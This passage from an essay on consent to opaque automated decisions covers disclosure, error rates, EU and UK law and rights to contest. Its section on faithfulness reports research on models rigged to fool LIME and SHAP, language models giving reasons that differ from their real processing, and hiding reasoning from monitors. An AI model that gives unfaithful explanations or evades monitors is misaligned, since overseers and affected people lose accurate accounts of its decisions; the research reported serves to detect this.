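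Allocation can also undermine a patient's consent to the treatments she is still offered. Suppose a model gives her low priority for an expensive drug, and her doctor then describes two cheaper treatments as her only options. *McCulloch* lets a doctor leave out treatments he considers clinically unreasonable, but this drug may be the best treatment available, and the hospital has ruled it out to save money. The patient will agree to one of the cheaper treatments without knowing that the drug exists. If the doctor told her about it, she could ask the hospital to reconsider or look for the drug elsewhere.

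## What a person can be told about an opaque system, and what they understand

A doctor can disclose only what somebody has found out. Specialists had reviewed 500 old recommendations, so the 78-year-old in the last section could learn how often the model was wrong about men over 75. A duty to disclose facts about an opaque system is therefore partly a duty to pay for finding them, and some facts cost much more to find than others.

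### From cheap facts to expensive ones

The table lists what a deploying party could tell an affected person, roughly in order of cost.

| Fact | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|
| That a machine decides | Nothing, because the deploying party already knows. |
| What it decides | Checking which results are possible, who acts on them and whether anyone can overrule them. |
| Which data it uses | Listing the inputs, including any that come from other firms. |
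| How often it errs, and for whom | Testing it on cases where somebody knows the right answer, with enough people from each group. |
| What would have changed the result | Running the model again on altered versions of one person's data. |
| Why it decided as it did | Studying the model's inner workings, perhaps without success. |

Nobody has to understand the model to supply the first three facts. A lender can tell an applicant that a neural network will decide, that the answer will be yes or no, and that the inputs include her address and payment record. The network's complexity is not a valid reason to leave these facts out.

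The firm that deals with the customer may not have the other facts, though. A phone company that buys scores from a credit agency can't rerun the agency's model and may not know what data went into it. Unless its contract with the agency gives it a right to this information, it has little to tell the customer.

A person can learn the first four facts before she agrees to anything. The last two usually concern a particular result, so they mostly help her challenge a decision rather than choose in advance whether to accept it.

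### Which error rate?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. If the lender accepted them all, 900 would repay and 100 would default. A model sorts them as follows:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Refused | 90 | 80 | 170 |

The model is right about 890 of 1,000 people, so the lender can advertise it as 89% accurate. But 90 of the 170 people it refuses, or 53%, would have repaid.

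The 89% accuracy figure is nearly useless to an applicant. A lender that accepted all 1,000 applicants without a model would be right in 900 cases, or 90%. The lender uses the model because it cuts the share of borrowers who default from 10% to 2.4%.

An applicant who knows she would repay needs a different figure before she applies, which is her risk of being wrongly refused. The model refuses 90 of the 900 people who would repay, so that risk is 10%. She can compare it with the risk at other lenders, and it matters more if a refusal would make her next application harder.

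The 53% becomes more useful to her once the model has refused her. Refusals are wrong slightly more often than they are right, so it is worth asking someone to review hers. The lender may still be right to keep the model, since few lenders could afford to lend to a group in which 47% would default.

Like the overall error rate in the prostate example, both figures are averages that can hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 900 good payers have recently moved to the country, and the model refuses 40 of them. Newcomers who would repay then have a 40% chance of being refused, compared with about 6% for everyone else who would repay.

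The 53% also depends on who applies. In a richer area, perhaps only 20 applicants in 1,000 would default. If the model were just as good at telling good payers from bad ones, it would refuse 16 of the defaulters and 98 of the good payers, so 86% of its refusals would be mistakes. A provider that has tested its model in one market therefore can't quote the same figure in another.

The lender probably doesn't know that 90 of the people it refused would have repaid. Its accounts show how many of its 830 borrowers default, which is the figure it needs to protect itself. Applicants need to know how many of the 170 people refused would have repaid, and to estimate that, the lender would have to lend to some of them. If it tested 50 of them, picked at random, it should expect about 24 to default. Lenders have little reason to take on those bad loans for the applicants' sake, which is a good reason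 for regulators to require the test.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Vienna phone customer, called CK in the Court of Justice's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), couldn't even get an accurate account of her own credit score. A mobile operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

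The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B replied that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that D&B had infringed the GDPR, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that D&B had already done enough, and CK challenged that decision in court.

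The Vienna court found clear signs that D&B's information was wrong. The score D&B had sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court's expert thought D&B should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

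The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. D&B couldn't use the complexity of its process as an excuse. It had to make clear which of her data it had used and explain why the "actual" profile differed from the score it had sent her.

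The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court might find such an explanation sufficient if D&B told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose an applicant needs 65 points to get a contract. Someone with no unpaid bills and a long-standing address scores 70. A recent move alone would reduce that to 66, and an unpaid bill alone would reduce it to 60. The applicant has both and scores 50. The company can tell her that she would have got the contract without the unpaid bill, but that a longer stay at her address wouldn't have been enough. If the bill belongs to the previous tenant, she can now see what to dispute much more easily than she could have from a page of algebra.

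This fits the purpose the Court of Justice gave for the right. People can't effectively express their view of an automated decision or contest it, as the GDPR allows, unless they understand the reasons for it.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another customer's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the judgment rules this out because the balance has to depend on the case. Letting an authority or court decide is sensible, but it means that CK may have to trust a judge's assurance that the explanation is accurate.

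CK was still waiting for a proper explanation more than five years after the federal court ruled in her favour, and any explanation would come after the refusal. The GDPR also requires companies to give meaningful information about the logic involved when they collect people's data, whether or not anyone asks. The judgment mentions this duty only in passing, but it may be more useful for consent. At that stage a company can't yet say what would change a person's result, but it can say which factors usually matter and in which direction.

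### The AI Act's right to an explanation

CK's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help someone whose loan a bank clerk refused after reading a model's recommendation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

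Article 86 requires less than the Court of Justice did in Dun & Bradstreet. "The model gave you a low score, and our staff followed it" describes the system's role, and perhaps the main element of the decision, without telling the applicant anything she could dispute. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the judgment should also guide how Article 86 is interpreted, and that deployers should explain such decisions without waiting for a request. Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already gives someone a right to an explanation.

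It isn't entirely clear whether anyone can use the new right yet. The EU amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended version, doesn't include Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment and in access to essential services. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. According to the recitals published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the delay was due to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

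A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could answer that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the amendment postponed the classification rules but not the list. Until a court settles this, she should rely on the GDPR if she can.

### Changing the result, or getting proper consideration

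An explanation can be valuable even to someone who doesn't want to contest a decision. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that people need explanations to shape their own lives. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causally explains its results. On the account he adopts, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, with other causes held fixed, would change the second. If a candidate would have got the job with better references, her weak references explain why she didn't get it, and once she knows this, she knows what to improve.

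By this definition, an opaque system hides how people could get a different result. Vaassen stresses that this is true even if the system is accurate, unbiased and trusted, and even if a second decision-maker checks its results. The candidate still wouldn't know what to do before she applies again. The same complaint applies to a hiring committee that never gives reasons, so he isn't holding machines to a higher standard than people.

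James Stacey Taylor thinks ignorance leaves a different kind of autonomy intact. A candidate's decision to apply can be entirely free even if she is unable to steer her life towards the job.

The objection about gaming applies here too. If applicants learn that a lender's model marks them down for filling in the form at night, they will fill it in during the day and be no more likely to repay. This is a serious objection for fraud detection. For credit and hiring, it is also a criticism of the model, because a factor that applicants can change so easily without becoming better borrowers or workers is a poor basis for judging them.

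Some results also depend on things that nobody can change, such as a past illness. Vaassen's argument still partly applies here, because he values being able to predict results as well as affect them. Someone who knows that she will be refused can save herself the effort of applying.

His account has an advantage when people agree in advance, because causal explanations can be hypothetical. Before signing, the courier whose pay a model sets could learn that accepting shifts quickly tends to lower her bonus, because the model uses quick acceptance to predict that she would work for less. She could then wait a little before accepting shifts, or look for another job.

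Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that beyond transparency and explanation, decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. Some of the duties are practical and others are epistemic, meaning they concern what the decision-maker knows or believes. In CK's case, the phone company may have failed her by turning her away because of a number without knowing whether it had anything to do with her ability to pay €10 a month. Explaining this to her later wouldn't put it right, just as a judge who hasn't read the file can't make up for it by describing how she reached her verdict.

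Whoever deploys a system can satisfy one of these views and fail the other. Suppose a lender tells applicants that it refuses everyone from certain postcodes. The applicants know what would change the result, and a few could move, but the lender hasn't considered any of them properly. A committee that studies every application carefully but never gives reasons does consider applicants properly, but it doesn't tell them what would change the result.

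For consent, the two views call for different remedies. The deploying party can meet much of Vaassen's concern by telling people more, but disclosure can't replace proper consideration, which the party has to give. A person might still be able to waive proper consideration, as trial participants do when they let chance choose their treatment, but she would have to know that she was waiving it. Wording such as "our system will assess your application" suggests that she is not waiving it.

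### Whether the explanation is true

D&B's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to understand but, if the Vienna court was right, did not describe the process that led to CK's refusal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the system did, and the words "actually applied" in the judgment make faithfulness a legal requirement.

The safest way to meet a requirement to explain decisions is to use a model simple enough for people to see how it reaches them, such as a table of points. Whoever deploys a more complicated model usually has to add an explanation afterwards.

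Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out a way to generate the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice later suggested. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the model and *y′* the score she needs. A computer searches for altered data *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large when the altered data don't produce the required score, and the second is large when they differ a lot from the real data. The weight λ determines how much reaching the score matters compared with staying close to the real data. The result is a small change to the data that would have turned a refusal into an approval.

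If the company searches with the model it really uses, the counterfactual is true of that model, but it can still be bad advice. "You would have qualified with €300 more a month" may be correct, but an applicant who has to change jobs to earn it may lose points for being new to her employer. Usually, several different changes would each have been enough to qualify, and the company chooses which one to mention.

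Another common method, SHAP, divides responsibility for a score among the factors. In a simple version, a program adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. For the invented phone applicant, the unpaid bill lowers her score by 10 points if the program adds it first and by 16 if it adds it after the recent move. SHAP therefore attributes 13 of the 20 points she lost to the bill and the other 7 to the move. Clearing the bill would raise her score from 50 to 66, enough for a contract, but she might conclude from the 13 points that it would raise her score only to 63, two points short.

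A model's developer can also rig such explanations. The methods that produce them feed the model many made-up cases, which often look different from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that judged real defendants only by their race but switched to a harmless rule for cases that looked made up. The explanations often listed an irrelevant feature, instead of race, as the reason for the model's decisions. An auditor would therefore need access to the model, not only to the company's explanations.

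Language models can give reasons in ordinary English, but those reasons may not be the real ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

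Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

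Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models repeatedly gave the same answer to both questions and argued for it each time. This happened in about 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in well under 1% for the best models. But consistency is easier to achieve than faithfulness, because a model that always gives the same wrong reason would pass this test.

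Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that in such cases models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing. But as models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out the steps, so this reassurance applies to fewer of them.

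These findings matter for the flooring subcontractor, whose award said that the model had considered all the evidence. More detailed reasons would be welcome, but an expert should test them. If the award says that the timesheets were unconvincing, the expert can run the case again without them, and then with typed copies. If removing them changes nothing but typed copies raise the award to $35,000, the handwriting was probably the real problem. Since a language model may answer differently each time, the expert should run each test repeatedly. The tests require access to the version of the model that decided the case, but not to its inner workings.

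### What people take in

A faithful explanation is no use to someone who doesn't understand it, and medical researchers have decades of evidence on how much people understand when they consent to clinical trials. *Participants' comprehension in informed consent for clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, 67% understood the risks and side effects, 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood randomisation. These figures hadn't improved in thirty years.

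Almost half of trial participants apparently don't understand that their treatment will be chosen at random, which weakens the comparison between an opaque model and random assignment in a trial. Some may believe that a doctor will choose the best treatment for them. Similarly, a customer who has just read that the decision will be made by a model may still imagine a person reviewing their file.

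Millum and Bromwich distinguish between what must be disclosed and what must be understood. Under this distinction, participants who forget a side effect can still have given valid consent. It is less clear that consent is valid when someone is wrong about who or what makes the decision, because she comes close to not knowing what she agreed to.

Some ways of informing people work better than others. *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) reviewed 42 trials. Videos and computer presentations significantly improved understanding in only 3 of 12 trials, and better forms did so in 6 of 15. Longer conversations with staff helped in 3 of 5 trials and came close to significance in the other two. Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes worked in all 5 trials that tried it, although participants may have just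 memorised the answers. The methods that worked best need a person's time, which a hospital can provide far more easily than a website can.

People also find risks easier to understand as counts of people than as percentages. "Of 170 people the model refuses, 90 would have repaid" is much easier to use than "the model refuses 10% of good payers, and 10% of applicants default". McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning*, compared the two formats across many experiments with similar problems. About 4% of people found the right answer from percentages, compared with 24% from counts. Since about three-quarters still got it wrong with counts, a lender should do the calculation for the applicant and state the result.

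Experiments on explanations of AI decisions often find that people feel better informed than they are. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people the decisions of a simple system and then asked them to predict further ones. Counterfactual explanations helped people predict more accurately than no explanation did, but no more accurately than a plain statement of causes did. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. This partly supports the Court of Justice's suggestion, since counterfactuals did improve understanding, but it also shows that a company can't measure its customers' understanding by asking whether they liked the explanation.

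Language models widen the gap between what people are told and what they understand. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy.

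Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

These participants were judging factual answers. A refused applicant may be harder to persuade, because she usually has a strong motive to look for mistakes. The danger is greater when she is first asked to agree, because she has no result to be suspicious of yet and a fluent description makes the system sound careful. An organization that wants to know whether people understand its system should ask them to predict something, such as whether missing a payment would affect their score, and publish how many get it right.

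### When the system changes

A person's understanding of a system can go out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while the name of the service customers were using stayed the same.

An applicant for a single loan deals with the version of the system running that day, so the lender only has to describe that one. Updates are a problem for lasting agreements, such as a courier's contract or an arbitration clause. The radical ignorance Steinberg identifies prevents anyone from describing every future version in advance, but not from describing each change when it happens.

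The deploying party shouldn't ask for consent after every change, because people would soon agree without reading. Research ethics offers a better threshold. American rules require researchers, when appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. By analogy, an update should call for fresh consent if something material the person was told is no longer true, or if the update expands what the system may do to them.

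The list of knowable facts helps to show when the company should ask for consent again. It should ask if a machine replaces the person who used to decide, if a tool that recommended pay starts to set it, or if the model begins to use location data. A repair that makes the system run faster doesn't need new consent. A new neural network with the same powers and data usually doesn't either, provided tests show similar error rates for each group. People didn't know how the old network worked, so their agreement can't have depended on that.

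Error rates are harder, because an update that helps most people can harm some of them. Suppose the lender's new model still refuses 80 of the 100 applicants who would default, but refuses only 70 of the 900 who would repay, down from 90. Its accuracy rises from 89% to 91%. If the old model also refused 40 of those 70, 50 good payers benefit from the change and 30 are newly refused. An announcement that accuracy has improved would be true but wouldn't help those 30 people. The lender should check whether the 30 have something in common and, if they do, warn people in that group.

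EU law also treats a significant change to a system as a reason to start again, although for a different purpose. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports that high-risk systems already on the market before the new deadlines need not comply unless someone significantly modifies them, though those for public authorities have only until the end of 2030. The recitals on EUR-Lex confirm that if a system's design changes significantly, its provider must comply in full. This rule protects people when a design changes, but it also gives providers a reason to keep an old, badly tested model in place. It covers only the provider's duties under the Act, so it doesn't require anyone to ask the affected people whether they still agree.

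Updates can also make an explanation out of date after someone has relied on it. The invented phone applicant learns that she would have qualified without the unpaid bill, so she pays it and applies again three months later. By then the company has a new model that gives more weight to her recent move, and it refuses her again. The first explanation was faithful when she received it. But because she spent money relying on it, the company should either have told her how long it would remain valid or have judged her second application by the old rule.

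## Freedom to refuse, contest and withdraw

Consent also has to be voluntary, which disclosure can't ensure. Suppose the phone company had told the refused applicant that a model would decide, which data it used and how often it was wrong about people like her. If every other phone company used the same scores, her only choices would still have been to sign or go without a phone. The law has responded partly by giving people rights after a decision, such as asking for a human or contesting the result.

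### When there is nowhere else to go

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, hold that consent is voluntary only if the person has reasonable alternatives, and people subject to automated systems often have none. There may be only one provider, as when a criminal court uses a risk score on a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use such systems. Or the only alternative may be impractical, such as a school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they never freely accepted.

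They conclude that consent can at best justify systems with stakes low enough that people can reasonably go without them. Consent could justify a model that recommends films, but not one that decides who gets a mortgage.

One objection is that a patient with a burst appendix can validly consent to surgery even though she has no reasonable alternative. One answer is that her illness, not her surgeon, took away her alternatives. A lender that could have a clerk read an applicant's file for a few euros, but insists on using the model, has itself removed an option. This answer is less useful when a whole industry automates, because each lender can say that it didn't create the situation and that the applicant was free to try elsewhere.

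The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti judges whether a choice is voluntary by the person's reasons for making it. In her 1998 article *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Daisy is free to leave her city but stays because she would die in the surrounding desert, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy can't cross the fence around her city, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to leave. A loan applicant who agrees to a model's decision because she expects it to be fairer than a bank manager's is like Wendy. Her agreement can be voluntary even if every lender uses a model.

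A lender can't tell from Wendy's and Daisy's clicks that only Daisy is trapped. It could find out by offering them a human decision on similar terms and seeing who takes it, but the offer would itself free Daisy by giving her an alternative.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR restricts some automated decisions even when the person has agreed to them. Article 22 works as follows:

1. **Is the decision based solely on automated processing?** According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a token human check doesn't take a decision outside the rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.
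2. **Does it have legal or similarly significant effects?** The GDPR's recitals mention the automatic refusal of an online credit application.
3. **Does an exception apply?** If the first two answers are yes, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent.
4. **Are there safeguards?** A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.
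5. **Does the decision use sensitive data, such as health records?** The company then needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, as well as safeguards.

The fourth step departs from ordinary contract law, which usually holds people to what they sign. Under Article 22, someone who explicitly consented to an automated decision can still challenge it.

Her consent must also be freely given, which requires that she can refuse or withdraw it without detriment. A court must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service didn't need. The GDPR's recitals add that consent is doubtful where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but it must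 prove that the consent was free, and its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether it was. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the whole service, although the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an alternative without that processing.

If the courier would lose her job for refusing to let a model set her pay, her consent would probably fail all of these tests. European regulators think employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's use of their data. Her employer would therefore do better to argue that the automated decision is necessary for her contract than to rely on consent. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how strictly courts interpret "necessary".

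A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A loan applicant can stop the decision by withdrawing before the model runs. Withdrawing after a refusal doesn't get her the loan, so she has to contest the refusal instead.

### When a score is the decision

Companies used to be able to avoid Article 22 easily. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score and that a bank made the decision, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

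The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* in December 2023. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

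The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. This matters for consent because someone who never learns about a score can't object to it.

The ruling fits one of Stone and Mittelstadt's concerns. They assume that a lender may already be entitled to set the terms of its loans, and ask what entitles the outside firm that designs the lender's model to share that power. OQ had asked a bank for a loan, but she had no contract with SCHUFA and hadn't explicitly consented to its decision, so SCHUFA needed a law authorising its scoring. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly did so.

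The phrase "draws strongly" leaves some room for dispute. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but this is less obvious for a bank that refuses 60% after reading their files. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar question in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

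### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. The proposal would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automation could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

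This change would matter more to the phone customer than any reform of consent. At present she can argue that nobody needs a fully automated decision to sell a €10 phone contract, since a clerk could check her payment record. The Commission's text would remove that argument, and the company wouldn't need her consent, so it wouldn't matter whether she was free to refuse.

EU governments have been more cautious, but they took up the same idea. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) says an April draft kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. The draft moved the looser reading of "necessary" to a recital, which helps courts interpret an article but can't override it. The governments' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which probably keeps this compromise. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for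 Digital Omnibus talks*, says the last revisions strengthened trade secret protection and added a report on the burden on small companies.

The European Parliament hasn't adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects a common position in February. Negotiations can't start until Parliament adopts one, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

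### Britain and California

Britain has already relaxed its rules further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and since February 2026 a firm has been able to make significant decisions by machine on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The firm must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data.

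A British lender doesn't have to pretend that applicants chose its model, which is more honest than asking them to click to agree when they can't refuse. But the law then relies almost entirely on what happens after the decision, so if the review is poor, the applicant is worse off than before.

California's privacy regulator requires covered businesses, from 1 January 2027, to tell people before using automated technology to make a significant decision about matters such as lending, housing, employment or healthcare. People can generally opt out, but a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The business can therefore choose whether people may opt out before the decision or appeal after it.

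Under a further exception, a company needn't offer workers an opt-out from a system it uses solely to set pay or assign work, if the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A Californian courier might be unable to refuse a model that predicts how little pay she will accept, because the model works as the company intended and exploiting her reluctance to quit isn't in itself unlawful discrimination.

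California also counts a person as involved in the decision only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the result. If she meets these conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. The definition is sensible, but only the business knows whether she actually did the analysis.

### Consent as a continuing relationship

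These laws treat later review as a safeguard added to consent. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that it is part of consent itself. They reject the view that informed consent is complete once a person says yes. On their account, companies use people's data in ways that neither side can predict, so consent at the start is always incomplete, and the person needs an assurance that she can trust the company with what follows. A company gives that assurance by being ready to explain itself afterwards, so a right to a later explanation helps to complete the original consent.

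They distinguish *remedial* explanations, which people can demand after a system has harmed or wronged them, from *updating* explanations, which tell people what has changed so that they can decide whether to opt out. Updating explanations partly address the radical ignorance that Steinberg describes.

One example is the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in 2019. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's husband got a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs then stated that it didn't base decisions on gender, but it didn't explain her limit.

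The view has a problem with timing. If her consent was incomplete when she applied, a good explanation three months later can't change what she knew then. Kim and Routledge can reply that the assurance exists from the start, much as a warranty protects a buyer before anything breaks. This seems right, but it means that a credible commitment to explain, not the explanation itself, supports her consent. A company with a record of ignoring requests for explanations can't make that commitment credibly, however good its form is.

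They also claim that only readiness to explain gives this assurance, but the Apple Card case suggests otherwise. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency. An explanation to one customer could not have shown that, but it could help her find a mistake in her own file, which the regulator's report can't do.

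### Refusing and contesting AI in medicine

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a more demanding right in *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They think a patient should be able to insist that a doctor diagnose her and plan her treatment without AI, because doctors help patients work out what they value, which a model may not do, and because models can be biased and opaque. They add that a patient may reasonably worry about what AI will do to healthcare as a whole, so she doesn't have to show that AI would harm her.

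Ploug and Holm's right goes beyond the ordinary right to refuse treatment. Cohen's patient with prostate cancer can reject the surgery that a model recommended, but their right would also have let him ask his doctor to form her own view without consulting the model.

A right to refuse the software depends on someone providing an alternative. In parts of Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays because there aren't enough radiologists, so patients who refuse it may get no diagnosis. In richer countries, hospitals would have to keep doctors who can still do the work unaided. That could be expensive if few patients used the right, though those doctors would also be able to notice when the model goes wrong.

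In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that patients should also be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so, they need information about the system's use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the clinicians divided the work. Knowing how the work was divided is particularly useful, because patients have less reason to question a diagnosis if they think two doctors reached it independently than if they know both read the same output.

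Their later article *The right to a second opinion on AI diagnostics* (2023) argues that the second opinion needn't come from a doctor, and that another independent AI system might be enough. This would make second opinions much cheaper, but independence is hard to establish. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Diagnostic models may behave differently, but a hospital should check before it treats two matching answers as confirmation.

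### Few people appeal

Being able to challenge or withdraw from decisions later can't make up for ignorance at the start if people don't do it. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, although they cover decisions by people as well as by software. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, mostly for people over 65, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that these insurers refused 3.2 million requests wholly or partly in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. In the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in the same year, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials.

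The high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage could mean that many of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong too. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 81.7% of all refusals were wrong.

The lender from the last section wrongly refused 90 people who would have repaid. If they appealed and won at the Medicare Advantage rates, about 11 would appeal and 9 would succeed, leaving 81 mistakes in place. At the marketplace rates, probably none of the 90 would get a loan. If a share *a* of wrongly refused people appeal and reviewers correct a share *r* of those cases, appeals fix *a* × *r* of the mistakes. Even if reviewers corrected 81.7% of the cases they saw, about 61% of the wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal for the lender to fix half its mistakes.

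A lender can easily lower *a* without breaking any promise, for example by requiring a letter or taking two months to answer. Applicants with the least time and confidence are the most likely to give up, and they also had the fewest alternatives to begin with.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

An appeal is also of little use if the reviewer repeats the model's answer. In the mammogram study, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, and people who review job and loan decisions seem to have similar problems.

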